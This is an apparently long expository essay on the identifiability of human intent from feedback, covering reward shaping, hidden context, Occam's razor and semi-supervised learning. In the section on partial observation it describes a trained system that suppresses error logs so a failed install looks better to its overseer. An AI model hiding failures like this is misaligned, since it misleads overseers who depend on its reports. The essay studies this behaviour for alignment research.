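| Feedback | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best behaviour? |
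|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | Only the rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Exact scores for whole episodes | Shaping with zero potential at the start | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of whole episodes | At least the same shaping, and positive scaling | Not when outcomes are uncertain |
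| Error-free choices between gambles over episodes | The same shaping, and positive scaling | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a noisily rational expert | Any shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes | Yes |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any reward that makes the same actions best in the states she visits | Yes |

Except for comparisons of parts, all these kinds of feedback also leave open the rewards of steps that no episode can reach.

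Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones because they give only the order of the outcomes. An overseer ranks three outcomes the same way whether they are worth 0, 1 and 10 to her or 0, 9 and 10. But suppose a system must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best and the worst. The gamble is worth 5 in both cases, so it is better than the middle outcome in the first case and worse in the second. Asking her to choose between gambles would distinguish the two cases.

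The advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on knowing the form of the noise. If the learner does not know how sharply the overseer's choices respond to differences in value, it cannot distinguish a large difference that affects her choices weakly from a small one that affects them strongly, so it again cannot recover the scale of her preferences.

The "yes" for perfect demonstrations also assumes that the system finds the best behaviour. These demonstrations need not show which of two inferior behaviours is worse, so a system that doesn't find the best one may get no guidance about which alternatives are safer. Comparisons between inferior episodes would provide that guidance.

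Skalse and colleagues show that combining different kinds of feedback reduces the ambiguity whenever each kind rules out something the others leave open. They also note that most kinds leave similar ambiguities in any one environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

### Using a learned reward somewhere new

Differences between reward functions that are harmless in one environment can matter when developers reuse the reward in another, such as when they train a robot in simulation and then deploy it. Potential shaping is safe to carry over if the discount factor γ stays the same and the reward function depends on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, carrying the shaping over can be unsafe.

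Suppose in the new environment two-thirds of drafts get lost, and losing a draft ends the task with no report. Under the original reward, writing a draft first is now worth 0.9 × 1/3 × 10 = 3 points, so finishing directly for 4 points is better. The shaped reward still gives 9 points for writing a draft, so a system that learned this reward will keep writing drafts.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study what demonstrations reveal about rewards of this kind. They assume a demonstrator who usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. If π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, the rewards that fit her behaviour are exactly those of the form

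f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next state),

where λ measures how random her choices are and v can be any function of the state. A task with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards. Her action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves n free, one value of v for each state.

Observing the overseer in a second environment can supply the missing numbers. In the draft example with λ = 1, an overseer with the original reward writes a draft 99.3% of the time when drafts are safe and 26.9% of the time when two in three get lost. With the shaped reward, she would write one 99.3% of the time in both cases. Under the original reward, her log-odds of writing a draft fall from 5 to −1, and dividing that drop of 6 by 0.9 × 2/3 gives the 10 points for finishing. Observing her with γ = 0.3 instead of 0.9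 would reveal the same 10 points, because both changes reduce the present value of a finished draft to 3.

In general, Cao and colleagues prove that two environments or two discount factors determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in how actions lead to future states. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the method fails if one can shape the reward in each environment so that the two shaped rewards are identical. Environments that barely differ are little help in practice. If only one draft in a hundred got lost, an error of 0.1 in the measured change in log-odds would cause an error of about 11 points in the inferred reward.

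When rewards depend on the outcome of a step, an expert's decisions may not reveal which outcome the expert prefers. Suppose a courier delivers on time half the time. The expert's decisions about using the courier reveal only the average reward, so they fit 10 points for on-time delivery and −10 for late delivery just as well as the reverse, since both average zero. With a courier who is on time 90% of the time, the averages become 8 and −8. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the outcome probabilities change, some reward fits the old data perfectly and matches any set of average values we choose for the actions. Comparisons between an episode with on-time delivery and one with late delivery would reveal which outcome the expert prefers.

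### An overseer who sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption we have made so far, that the overseer knows what she is judging. In the paper's model, she sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what happened, and scores the episode by its average value under that belief. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback treats her score as the value of what really happened, so with unlimited feedback it favours whatever looks best to her.

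In one example, a system installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The system can suppress error messages so that a failed installation does not appear in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6 points instead of 5. When the log does not mention CUDA, the overseer cannot tell whether the system hid a failure or never tried to install it.

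Suppose the installation works half the time, and when the log is silent, she thinks there is a 1/2 probability of a hidden failure. The policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | True average value | Value as the overseer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and suppress errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The system learns to suppress errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that, compared with the best policy, the learned one looks better to the overseer and makes her overestimate the outcome by more on average. In this example, the system benefits from suppressing errors unless she suspects a hidden failure with probability above 5/6.

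An overseer's suspicion can also make the system behave worse. If the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, the system should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1 point. But an overseer who thinks there is a 90% chance that a failure was hidden scores that at −4.4. She correctly scores trying CUDA with the errors visible at −2.5, so the system makes an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding errors. This is called overjustification. The learned policy reduces how much she underestimates the outcome, but it achieves less true value.

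Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best to her must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if it is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best to her. The proof assumes that events fully determine what she observes. The theorem describes perfect optimisation with unlimited feedback, so it does not predict how often real systems behave this way. It does imply that more of the same feedback won't help.

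A learner that knows the overseer's beliefs can do better by looking for a reward that would explain her scores given what she thought had happened. Some ambiguity may remain, because her feedback stays the same if the returns change in a way that averages to zero under her belief for every log she could see.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the system suppressed errors. If the overseer thinks both cases are equally likely, her feedback reveals only the average of their values. Each is actually worth 10 points, but values of 110 with suppression and −90 without would fit her feedback equally well, and a learner that settled on those values would suppress errors even in the original environment. Logging the commands as well as their output would remove this ambiguity.

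In another example, the learner can resolve the ambiguity without any extra observation. A system installs Python and then may try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so a silent log could mean success or no attempt. But other logs, whose meaning is clear, contain enough of the same steps for the learner to determine the value of stopping after Python. The learner can then work out the value of a silent success from the overseer's average for a silent log.

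Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated overseer in four versions of these tasks. Standard training missed the best policy in all four. Training that took the overseer's beliefs into account found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback had left the answer open. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns, but in practice it is difficult to know what an overseer believes at all.

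### Modelling what she believes

Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events on a computer, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a simpler model in which the overseer thinks in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or contains a security vulnerability. The true value of an episode is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much she likes it. Her score uses the same weights but applies them to the features she believes are there.

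Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if any change in the weights that leaves all the evaluator's scores the same also leaves all the true values the same. The ambiguity disappears exactly when the model is complete. In particular, the model is complete if the features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator has at some point believed she was seeing.

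One example has four features: vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. The overseer looks at four programs and sees no vulnerability in any of them, although one contains a vulnerability. The weight she puts on vulnerabilities therefore never affects her feedback, so the learner could infer that she likes them.

Suppose she also rates a program with a vulnerability that she does notice. She gives it −4, and gives 6 to the program whose vulnerability she missed. She believed that both programs were valid and differed only in that one had a vulnerability, so the weight she puts on a vulnerability must be −4 − 6 = −10. The learner can then correct her rating of 6 to −4, because the two programs actually have the same features. She needs to spot only one vulnerability, as long as the learner knows which ones she missed.

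Prior knowledge can replace an observation. Another example uses a child's scores for four stories to infer how much weight she gives each of four features. If her weights on scariness and moral lessons are already known to be exact opposites, three stories are enough.

The main results assume that the overseer can report a number for each observation and that the learner knows both the features and the overseer's beliefs. Lang and Forré relax the second assumption. The learner may use a broader model if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the overseer's real belief model allows. If the broader model is also complete, it gives the right answer. Broadening the model can add ambiguity but never reduce it, so completeness becomes harder to achieve. They suggest building such a model from a large language model's internal representations but do not test this. The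 learner would still need to know when the overseer was mistaken, and the overseer can't label errors she hasn't noticed. Giving her, or someone else, a full view of a sample of cases would provide that information more directly.

### Annotators who differ for unrecorded reasons

Companies usually pool feedback from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but is missing from the preference model's training data, such as who gave each answer and what they wanted. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning combines people's preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

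Take three summaries of the same report, with full figures, some figures or no figures. Analysts make up 60% of the annotators and rank them full, some, none. The other 40% are general readers, who rank them some, none, full. The average points per annotator are:

- full figures: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- some figures: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
- no figures: 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

If developers show every pair equally often, the reward model ranks the summary with some figures first, although 60% of annotators prefer full figures to it. That may be a sensible compromise, but it depends on which options the developers include. Without the third summary, full figures would rank first. The reward model's ranking also doesn't show that no single summary suits both groups. A record of each annotator's job would let a system give each group the summary it prefers.

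Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If the analysts falsely rank "some figures" last, its score drops to 0.8 and "full figures" wins with 1.2.

One remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that people may disagree about the reply. In experiments with chatbots, this method identified hidden context and made the models less vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training). However, anonymous comparisons can't always show why answers vary, because annotators who disagree with each other can produce the same data as annotators who each find the choice difficult.

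Even with two options, unlimited anonymous comparisons may not reveal which is better on average. Suppose 60% of answers favour reply A over reply B. Everyone might mildly prefer A and pick it 60% of the time, in which case A is better on average. Or three quarters of people might prefer A by about 1.4 points on the Bradley-Terry scale and pick it 80% of the time, while the rest find A worse by 10 points and almost never pick it. That also gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%, but B is then better on average by about 1.5 points.

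*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much this kind of ambiguity can reduce average satisfaction. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average the method achieves. It depends on β, which measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. When β is large, the lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about β/2, so with β = 20 the best achievable average could be ten times what people get.

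Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a policy that no rival would beat in a majority of comparisons, rather than giving each reply a single score. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a worse guarantee, and an exponentially worse one when the model must stay close to its pretrained version. If the compared pairs are not independent draws from one distribution, the distortion of ordinary RLHF has no upper limit. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be far smaller.

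Gölz and colleagues leave open whether a little extra information could overcome the limit. In the two-reply example, asking each person twice and linking their two answers would be enough. If everyone mildly prefers A, 36% of people will pick it both times. If a quarter of people strongly dislike A, 48% will pick it both times. This assumes that people answer afresh the second time rather than repeating what they remember saying.

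## Can a bias toward simplicity settle what feedback leaves open?

The limits in the previous section apply even to a learner that knows exactly how the overseer turns her wishes into answers. Real learners don't know this, so they have to use the same evidence to infer both what she wants and how she errs. When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor, and many learning algorithms have a similar bias. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this rule cannot separate a person's wants from her mistakes.

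### One purchase, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy lists what she would do in every situation. The planner contains all her skill, biases and blind spots. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows her whole policy and her environment, so it would learn nothing more by watching her for longer.

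For example, suppose an overseer buys the same bag of rice every week for 20 weeks. Two shops sell it, and each week one of them charges £1 less, though not always the same one. She buys the cheaper bag every week except week 12. Most people would say she wanted to save money and misread a price, but other explanations fit her purchases equally well.

| Her planner | Her reward | What an assistant serving that reward would buy |
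|---|---|---|
| Picks what she wants, except in week 12 | Saving money | The cheaper bag every week |
| Picks what she doesn't want, except in week 12 | Losing money | The dearer bag every week |
| Always picks what she wants | Exactly what she bought | The cheaper bag, but the dearer one in week 12 |
| Always picks what she doesn't want | The opposite of what she bought | The dearer bag, but the cheaper one in week 12 |
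| Buys the same bags whatever she wants | Nothing | Either bag |

She could want either bag in any week, so there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible patterns of wants, and each one fits her purchases when combined with the right pattern of mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result in one line. Any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns that policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after a family of results showing that no method succeeds on every problem without assumptions.

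The same conclusion follows from the formula for a noisy comparison, 1 − h(p), which gives zero bits if the learner thinks each purchase has an even chance of being a mistake. By the same formula, an overseer who is right 10% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the learner knows which she is.

Observing her in other environments can expose potential shaping, but it need not help here, because she might make different mistakes in each environment.

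Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible damage by regret, the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy. They use a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an assistant does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible. This is because an assistant that does well on the reward under which the worst policy loses the most does badly on the opposite reward. Its regrets on the two add up to at least the maximum, so one of them must be at least half of it.

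If the assistant scores a point for each week it buys the bag she wants, the largest possible regret is 20 points. Tossing a coin every week loses 10 points on average whatever she wants, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. This is a worst case over all rewards, including absurd ones, so it doesn't predict how much a real assistant would lose.

### Where a short program puts the exception

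A learner that prefers simple explanations needs a measure of simplicity, such as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. A million ones in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than that can reproduce it. A simplicity prior gives an explanation of complexity K a starting probability of roughly 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the probability.

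A short program for the overseer's purchases would contain the rule "buy the cheaper bag" and an exception for week 12. Picking out one week in 20 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The exception belongs in the planner if the purchase was a mistake, and in the reward if she wanted the more expensive bag that week. The program is about as long either way, so the learner can't tell from its length whether she made a mistake.

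Armstrong and Mindermann prove a similar result for every policy. Start with any program that outputs a planner and a reward that fit. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy. A few more lines then turn the policy into any of three "degenerate" explanations:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else;
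- the same planner and reward with both signs reversed.

Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most c bits longer than the program we started with, where the constant c is the length of the extra lines. Since we could have started with the simplest explanation, the degenerate ones are within c bits of the minimum. An explanation and its opposite also differ in length by at most c bits, because reversing the signs of a planner and its reward takes very little code, and reversing them again restores the original.

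The constant c depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol and every rival is enormously long. They restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which c is intuitively small. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that published the paper, asked for an upper limit on the corresponding constant in the draft.

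The size of c matters because, under a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability. If c is 10, the theorem allows the true explanation to be about 1,000 times as probable as its opposite, and if c is 50, about 10¹⁵ times. However, the theorem doesn't establish which of the two is simpler. An economist may describe a person as maximising benefits, while an engineer describes the same person as minimising costs, in a program of the same length. An assistant that mistook those costs for rewards would pursue everything the person tries to avoid.

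Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself.

### What simplicity can settle

Bayesian inference can favour simpler explanations even without a prior that prefers them, which *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes as an automatic form of Occam's razor. An explanation that could accommodate almost any data spreads its probability thinly, so it gives little probability to the data that actually appeared.

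| Explanation | Probability of her exact purchases |
|---|---|
| She wants to save money and errs one week in ten | 0.0135 |
| She never errs, and wants the dearer bag one week in ten | 0.0135 |
| She wants to lose money and errs nine weeks in ten | 0.0135 |
| Her wants and mistakes are both random | 0.00000095 |

Her purchases are about 14,000 times more probable under each of the top three explanations than under the random one. Someone using Occam's razor can therefore infer that she has a rule and that week 12 broke it, but not whether she wanted what the rule gave her or whether the exception was a mistake, because her purchases are equally probable under all three.

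*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, compares this tie with one in physics, between general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as relativity predicts. Both theories make the same predictions, so no observation could favour either one, and nobody needs to choose between them. Preferences are different because an assistant acts on what it infers. A commenter on the post imagines a system that infers that people want heroin and that their failure to try it is a mistake. It could predict behaviour as well as a system that correctly infers that they don't want heroin, but its help would be disastrous.

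### Is the true explanation more complex?

So far the argument shows only that a simplicity prior leaves some explanations nearly tied. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, the prior would favour a degenerate explanation over the true one.

One reason to expect the true explanation to be more complex than the degenerate ones is that it must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate explanations don't need such details, because they treat every choice as perfect, perfectly wrong or aimless. Another reason is that judgements about mistakes vary between cultures and can change when a person hears an argument, which suggests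 that behaviour alone doesn't determine them. Finally, centuries of work on rationality have not produced a simple procedure for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

These reasons show only that the true explanation is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the same behaviour. That program might represent what the person wants and how she reasons, just as a short program for the positions of the planets would probably use the laws of motion. The degenerate explanations would then consist of the true one plus a few extra lines, so the true one would be the simplest.

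The the important quantity is the number of extra bits needed to mark the mistakes once all the behaviour is known. In the rice example, it is about 4.3 bits if she made exactly one mistake. Nobody knows the number for a human life. The NeurIPS reviewer who asked about the constant also objected that the draft assumed a large gap without justifying it, but found the reply convincing and raised the paper's score. A learner that already has a good model of people might need far fewer bits than a program written from scratch.

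Even if the conjecture is false, the tie between an explanation and its opposite remains.

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper has no experiments with people, and that existing methods often perform well without recovering the true reward. The second objection is fair for tasks that people do well, since a system can copy a good driver without inferring why she brakes. It is weaker when developers want a system to do better than the person it learns from.

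Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes predicting what people do from inferring what they want in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for a reasonable approximation of what the human wants. He writes that this problem remains wide open, even though the table covers all of the human's behaviour. A perfect predictor of a person can only imitate her. To do better than she does, a system needs a model of her mistakes to tell which parts of her behaviour to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought," he writes, "it's the main affair." He thinks a simple error model is good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city.

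### Normative assumptions

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and which planners count as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem with David Hume's claim that no description of what is can establish what ought to be.

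Two such assumptions are enough to determine what the overseer wants in the rice example. If she wants the same thing every week, her goal must be either to save money or to lose it. If she also gets what she wants in most weeks, her goal must be to save money. We can infer the one missing bit from her purchases if we make both assumptions, but we learn nothing from them if we make neither.

Asking her still requires an assumption. Her policy already includes everything she would say, so "I misread the price" is just more behaviour, and a planner that makes her misreport her wants would fit it too. To learn from the answer, the system has to assume that she is usually sincere and knows what she wants. Most people would grant this assumption, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds for systems that learn from deliberate feedback. The Bradley-Terry formula includes a similar assumption,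 that people choose the better reply more often than the worse one.

Examining how a person reaches a decision might help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls a bet by Bob. Bob can beat her only with an unlikely hand, but he has been playing very confidently. If Alice goes by the cards, she expects to win and is calling for the money. If she goes by Bob's confidence, she expects to lose and is calling to flatter him. The calculation behind the call would let us tell these motives apart, but only if we knew which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour.

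In a later talk, Armstrong argues that even a complete diagram of an agent may not be enough to identify its preferences. If someone erases the labels "knowledge" and "preferences", the two boxes can be interchangeable, since each combines with the other to produce an action. In the discussion afterwards, Daniel Filan suggested that a preference should be more than anything in the head that affects decisions. For example, preferring something should make a person more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed. He hopes that a fairly small set of assumptions would let a system use the psychology literature, which already contains a great deal about which choices are biases.

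Another approach treats biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower, which would make some planners far more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be very hard to do, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few assumptions help. They illustrate the problem with a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A system that attributes this to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can enjoy writing it again.

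Shah and colleagues simulated demonstrators moving around a grid with good and bad squares. Some were overconfident or too cautious, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some gave in to small nearby rewards. The researchers trained a neural network to predict a demonstrator's actions from a map and a reward, so the network served as a model of how the demonstrator plans. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar maps. That assumption is not enough to identify the reward, because behavior that is always the best under one reward is always the worst under its opposite. They therefore tried adding one of two other assumptions.

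In one version, the system was given the demonstrator's reward on some of the maps. It trained the planner on these maps, then held it fixed while searching for the rewards that explained behaviour on the others. In the other version, the system was given no rewards and learned the planner and the rewards together, under the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

In the experiments, learning the planner could give more accurate estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias. However, an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator did better than the learned one, because the network only approximated planning and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better networks could change this result, since the errors came from the networks used and not from a limit on information, but an extra assumption would still be needed.

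A bias the learner knows about can even make behaviour more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path reveals nothing about which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer which one it is.

### The simplicity that neural networks favour

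Neural networks do not search through programs in order of length, so the theorem about Kolmogorov complexity doesn't describe them directly. But they do seem to have their own simplicity bias, which *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) describes in its title. A small example shows how such a bias can arise without anyone designing it.

A simple artificial neuron takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the two weights and the constant can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. In 16 of them, the output is the same for all inputs. The other 11 settings each compute a different function. A setting picked at random therefore gives a constant output 59% of the time, although only 2 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs are constant.

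Simplicity in this sense has little to do with size. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that a simplicity bias can work against alignment even when the data single out the intended behaviour. They draw on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. It measures the complexity of a solution by a number λ, which is low when many nearby parameter settings work almost equally well. Suppose a simple solution has a slightly higher average loss on the training data than a complex one. After n examples, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple solution is approximately

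(difference in λ) × ln n − (difference in loss) × n.

The second term eventually dominates, because n grows faster than ln n, but this may take many examples. If the two solutions differ by 10 in λ and by 0.01 in average loss, the simple one remains more probable until about 9,100 examples. If the loss differs by only 0.001, because the solutions disagree on rarer cases, the simple one remains more probable until about 117,000 examples.

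If both solutions fit the data equally well, the second term is zero, and the odds in favour of the simpler one keep growing as a Bayesian learner sees more data of the same kind. This happens even though the data contain no evidence against the other solution. The learner may therefore become confident in the wrong solution when the data cannot identify the overseer's intent.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suspect that human values have so many exceptions and fine distinctions that many shortcuts are simpler than the intended behaviour. As evidence that real training follows the formula, they cite work by Carroll and colleagues, who trained small networks similar to language models on regression problems. The networks first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one based on memorising the training problems. This supports the claim that training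 can favour simplicity for a while. But the simple solution was the one that generalised, so the experiment gives no evidence that the simple solution is usually the misaligned one. It also involved no human preferences, and the formula describes Bayesian learning, which ordinary training only resembles.

Favouring simplicity over accuracy can even help a network learn preferences. A network that learns "buy the cheaper bag" and ignores week 12 predicts the overseer's purchases slightly less well but serves her better, because her mistake that week was a one-off. If she instead always bought the more expensive bag when its price ended in 99p, because she misjudges such prices, ignoring that habit would reduce accuracy every time it recurred. The total loss would grow in proportion to n, while the advantage of a simpler solution grows only with ln n. With enough data, a network trained to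 predict her choices would learn the habit, and a system that treats those choices as her preferences would buy her the more expensive rice.

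## What does unlabelled data reveal about intent?

In the rice example, the learner watched the overseer's own choices. Most of a language model's training data is text by other people, who never thought about her or her assistant. The information this text carries about her intent, I(U; X), may be large or zero, depending on how the text was produced.

Researchers have studied a simpler version of the problem, semi-supervised learning, since the 1960s, as *On semi-supervised learning* (2018) recounts. For example, a learner might have ten summaries that the overseer approved or rejected, and an archive of thousands that she has never seen. It has to predict her verdict on a new summary. The probability of any item and verdict together is

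P(item, verdict) = P(item) × P(verdict | item).

The archive reveals P(item), how common each kind of summary is, but the learner needs P(verdict | item), how likely she is to give each verdict on a given summary. If any pattern of verdicts could go with any archive, the learner can infer nothing about her verdicts from the archive, even if it knows P(item) exactly. Semi-supervised learning therefore has to assume some link between P(item) and P(verdict | item).

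### Two clusters of summaries

The assumption most commonly used to link unlabelled data to intent is the cluster assumption, which says that items in the same dense group get the same verdict. Suppose half the summaries in the archive have about 100 words and the other half have about 1,000, with none in between. The learner can find the two groups without any labels, but it can't tell which one the overseer prefers. If she judges all the summaries in a group alike, the learner needs only one label from each group to predict her verdict on any future summary.

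A learner needs more labels if it cannot choose which summaries a person labels. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) compares this with collecting a full set of coupons when each packet contains a random one. With K equally common groups, it takes roughly K log K labels to get at least one from each. On average, two groups take 3 labels and ten groups take 29, while a learner that can choose the summaries needs only ten labels for ten groups.

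In 1995, Vittorio Castelli and Thomas Cover worked out how quickly labels reduce error when the groups overlap, assuming that unlimited unlabelled data have already revealed the groups exactly. The labels then only have to show which group goes with which verdict. Unlabelled data can reveal the groups exactly only if the mixture is identifiable, meaning that no other set of groups would produce the same archive.

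Suppose the learner knows that the overseer approves 90% of the summaries in one group and 10% in the other, but not which group is which. With no labels, it predicts her verdict wrongly half the time. One label cuts the error to 18%, three labels to 12.2% and five to 10.7%. It can't fall below 10%, because her verdicts vary that much within each group. In general, if R is the error that no learner can avoid, the first label brings the error down to 2R(1 − R), and the excess over R then shrinks exponentially. This is much faster than in the reward model of Zhu and colleagues, where halving the error took four times as many comparisons. The learner needs so few labels here because it has already identified the two groups from the archive and only has to find out which is which. In 1996, Castelli and Cover showed that labels remain exponentially more valuable than unlabelled examples when the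 learner also has to estimate how common each group is.

Now suppose the overseer doesn't care about length and approves a summary only if its figures are correct. The archive is the same as before, and half the short summaries and half the long ones contain a wrong figure. A learner that extends each verdict to a whole group will be wrong half the time, however many labels it gets. A learner that ignored the groups could learn from the labels that she checks the figures.

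Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008) prove in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* that if a learner uses unlabelled data to discard candidate rules, and discards every rule close to the true one, its error stays above a fixed level however many labels it gets.

They also show that the cluster assumption can mislead a learner even when each group has its own verdict. Many methods put the boundary between verdicts where examples are scarcest. But two bell-shaped groups of equal width can overlap so much that they form a single peak, and the best boundary then runs through the top of that peak, where examples are most common. In another of their examples, one group is more spread out than the other, and the boundary at the sparsest point makes about a quarter more errors than the best one.

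### What the archive can do without a link

Ben-David and colleagues also asked how much unlabelled data can help a learner that assumes nothing about how items and verdicts are related. They considered the best case for unlabelled data, in which the learner knows P(item) exactly.

If an overseer accepts every summary up to some maximum length and rejects anything longer, a learner with only labels can use the length of the longest summary she has accepted as its estimate of her limit. It needs no more than ln(1/δ)/ε labels to have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner that also has the unlabelled archive can set its estimate at the median length of the archived summaries between the longest accepted one and the shortest rejected one, and it needs about half as many labels. For an error of at most 1% with 99.9% probability, 691 labels are enough without the archive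 and about 380 are enough with it.

No method can improve on this by much when the permitted error is small. The proof replaces each length with its percentile in the archive, which makes the lengths uniformly distributed if they have no gaps or clusters at a single value. The overseer's limit on length becomes a limit on percentile, so no such archive makes the problem easier than any other.

With the unlabelled archive, the learner needs fewer labels, even though the archive contains no information about what she wants. The archive shows which mistakes would be common, so the learner can choose the guess likely to produce the fewest mistakes. Needing fewer labels therefore does not prove that I(U; X), the mutual information between her preferences and the unlabelled data, is above zero.

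Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that, for any collection of possible rules, knowing the unlabelled archive reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, which may depend on the collection. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi confirmed much of this for finite collections in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (2013). They found that a learner allowed twice as many errors can do without the archive using at most a multiple of ln N times as many labels, where N is the number of rules. They also proved that no single constant works for all collections, so the benefit can grow without limit as the collections get richer.

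In their counterexample, each summary has n yes-or-no features, and the overseer approves exactly those summaries that have one particular feature. One feature appears in half of all summaries, and each of the others appears in 1%, independently. A learner that knows these frequencies from the archive can predict that the overseer wants the common feature if she approves at least two of ten labelled summaries, and that she will reject everything otherwise. If she wants a rare feature, predicting that she will reject everything is wrong only 1% of the time. The ten labels lead the learner to choose the wrong one of these two predictions at most about 1% of the time, however many features there are.

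Without the archive, the learner sees only the ten labelled summaries, and some rare features may match the overseer's verdicts by chance. If she approved five and rejected five, about 95 features in a trillion would match. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019) prove in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* that the number of labels a learner needs without unlabelled data grows in proportion to log n. This growth is very slow because chance matches are so rare. In the example, we should expect one match for about every ten billion features. Golovnev and colleagues also prove that unlabelled data are useless if the overseer's rule could be any function at all.

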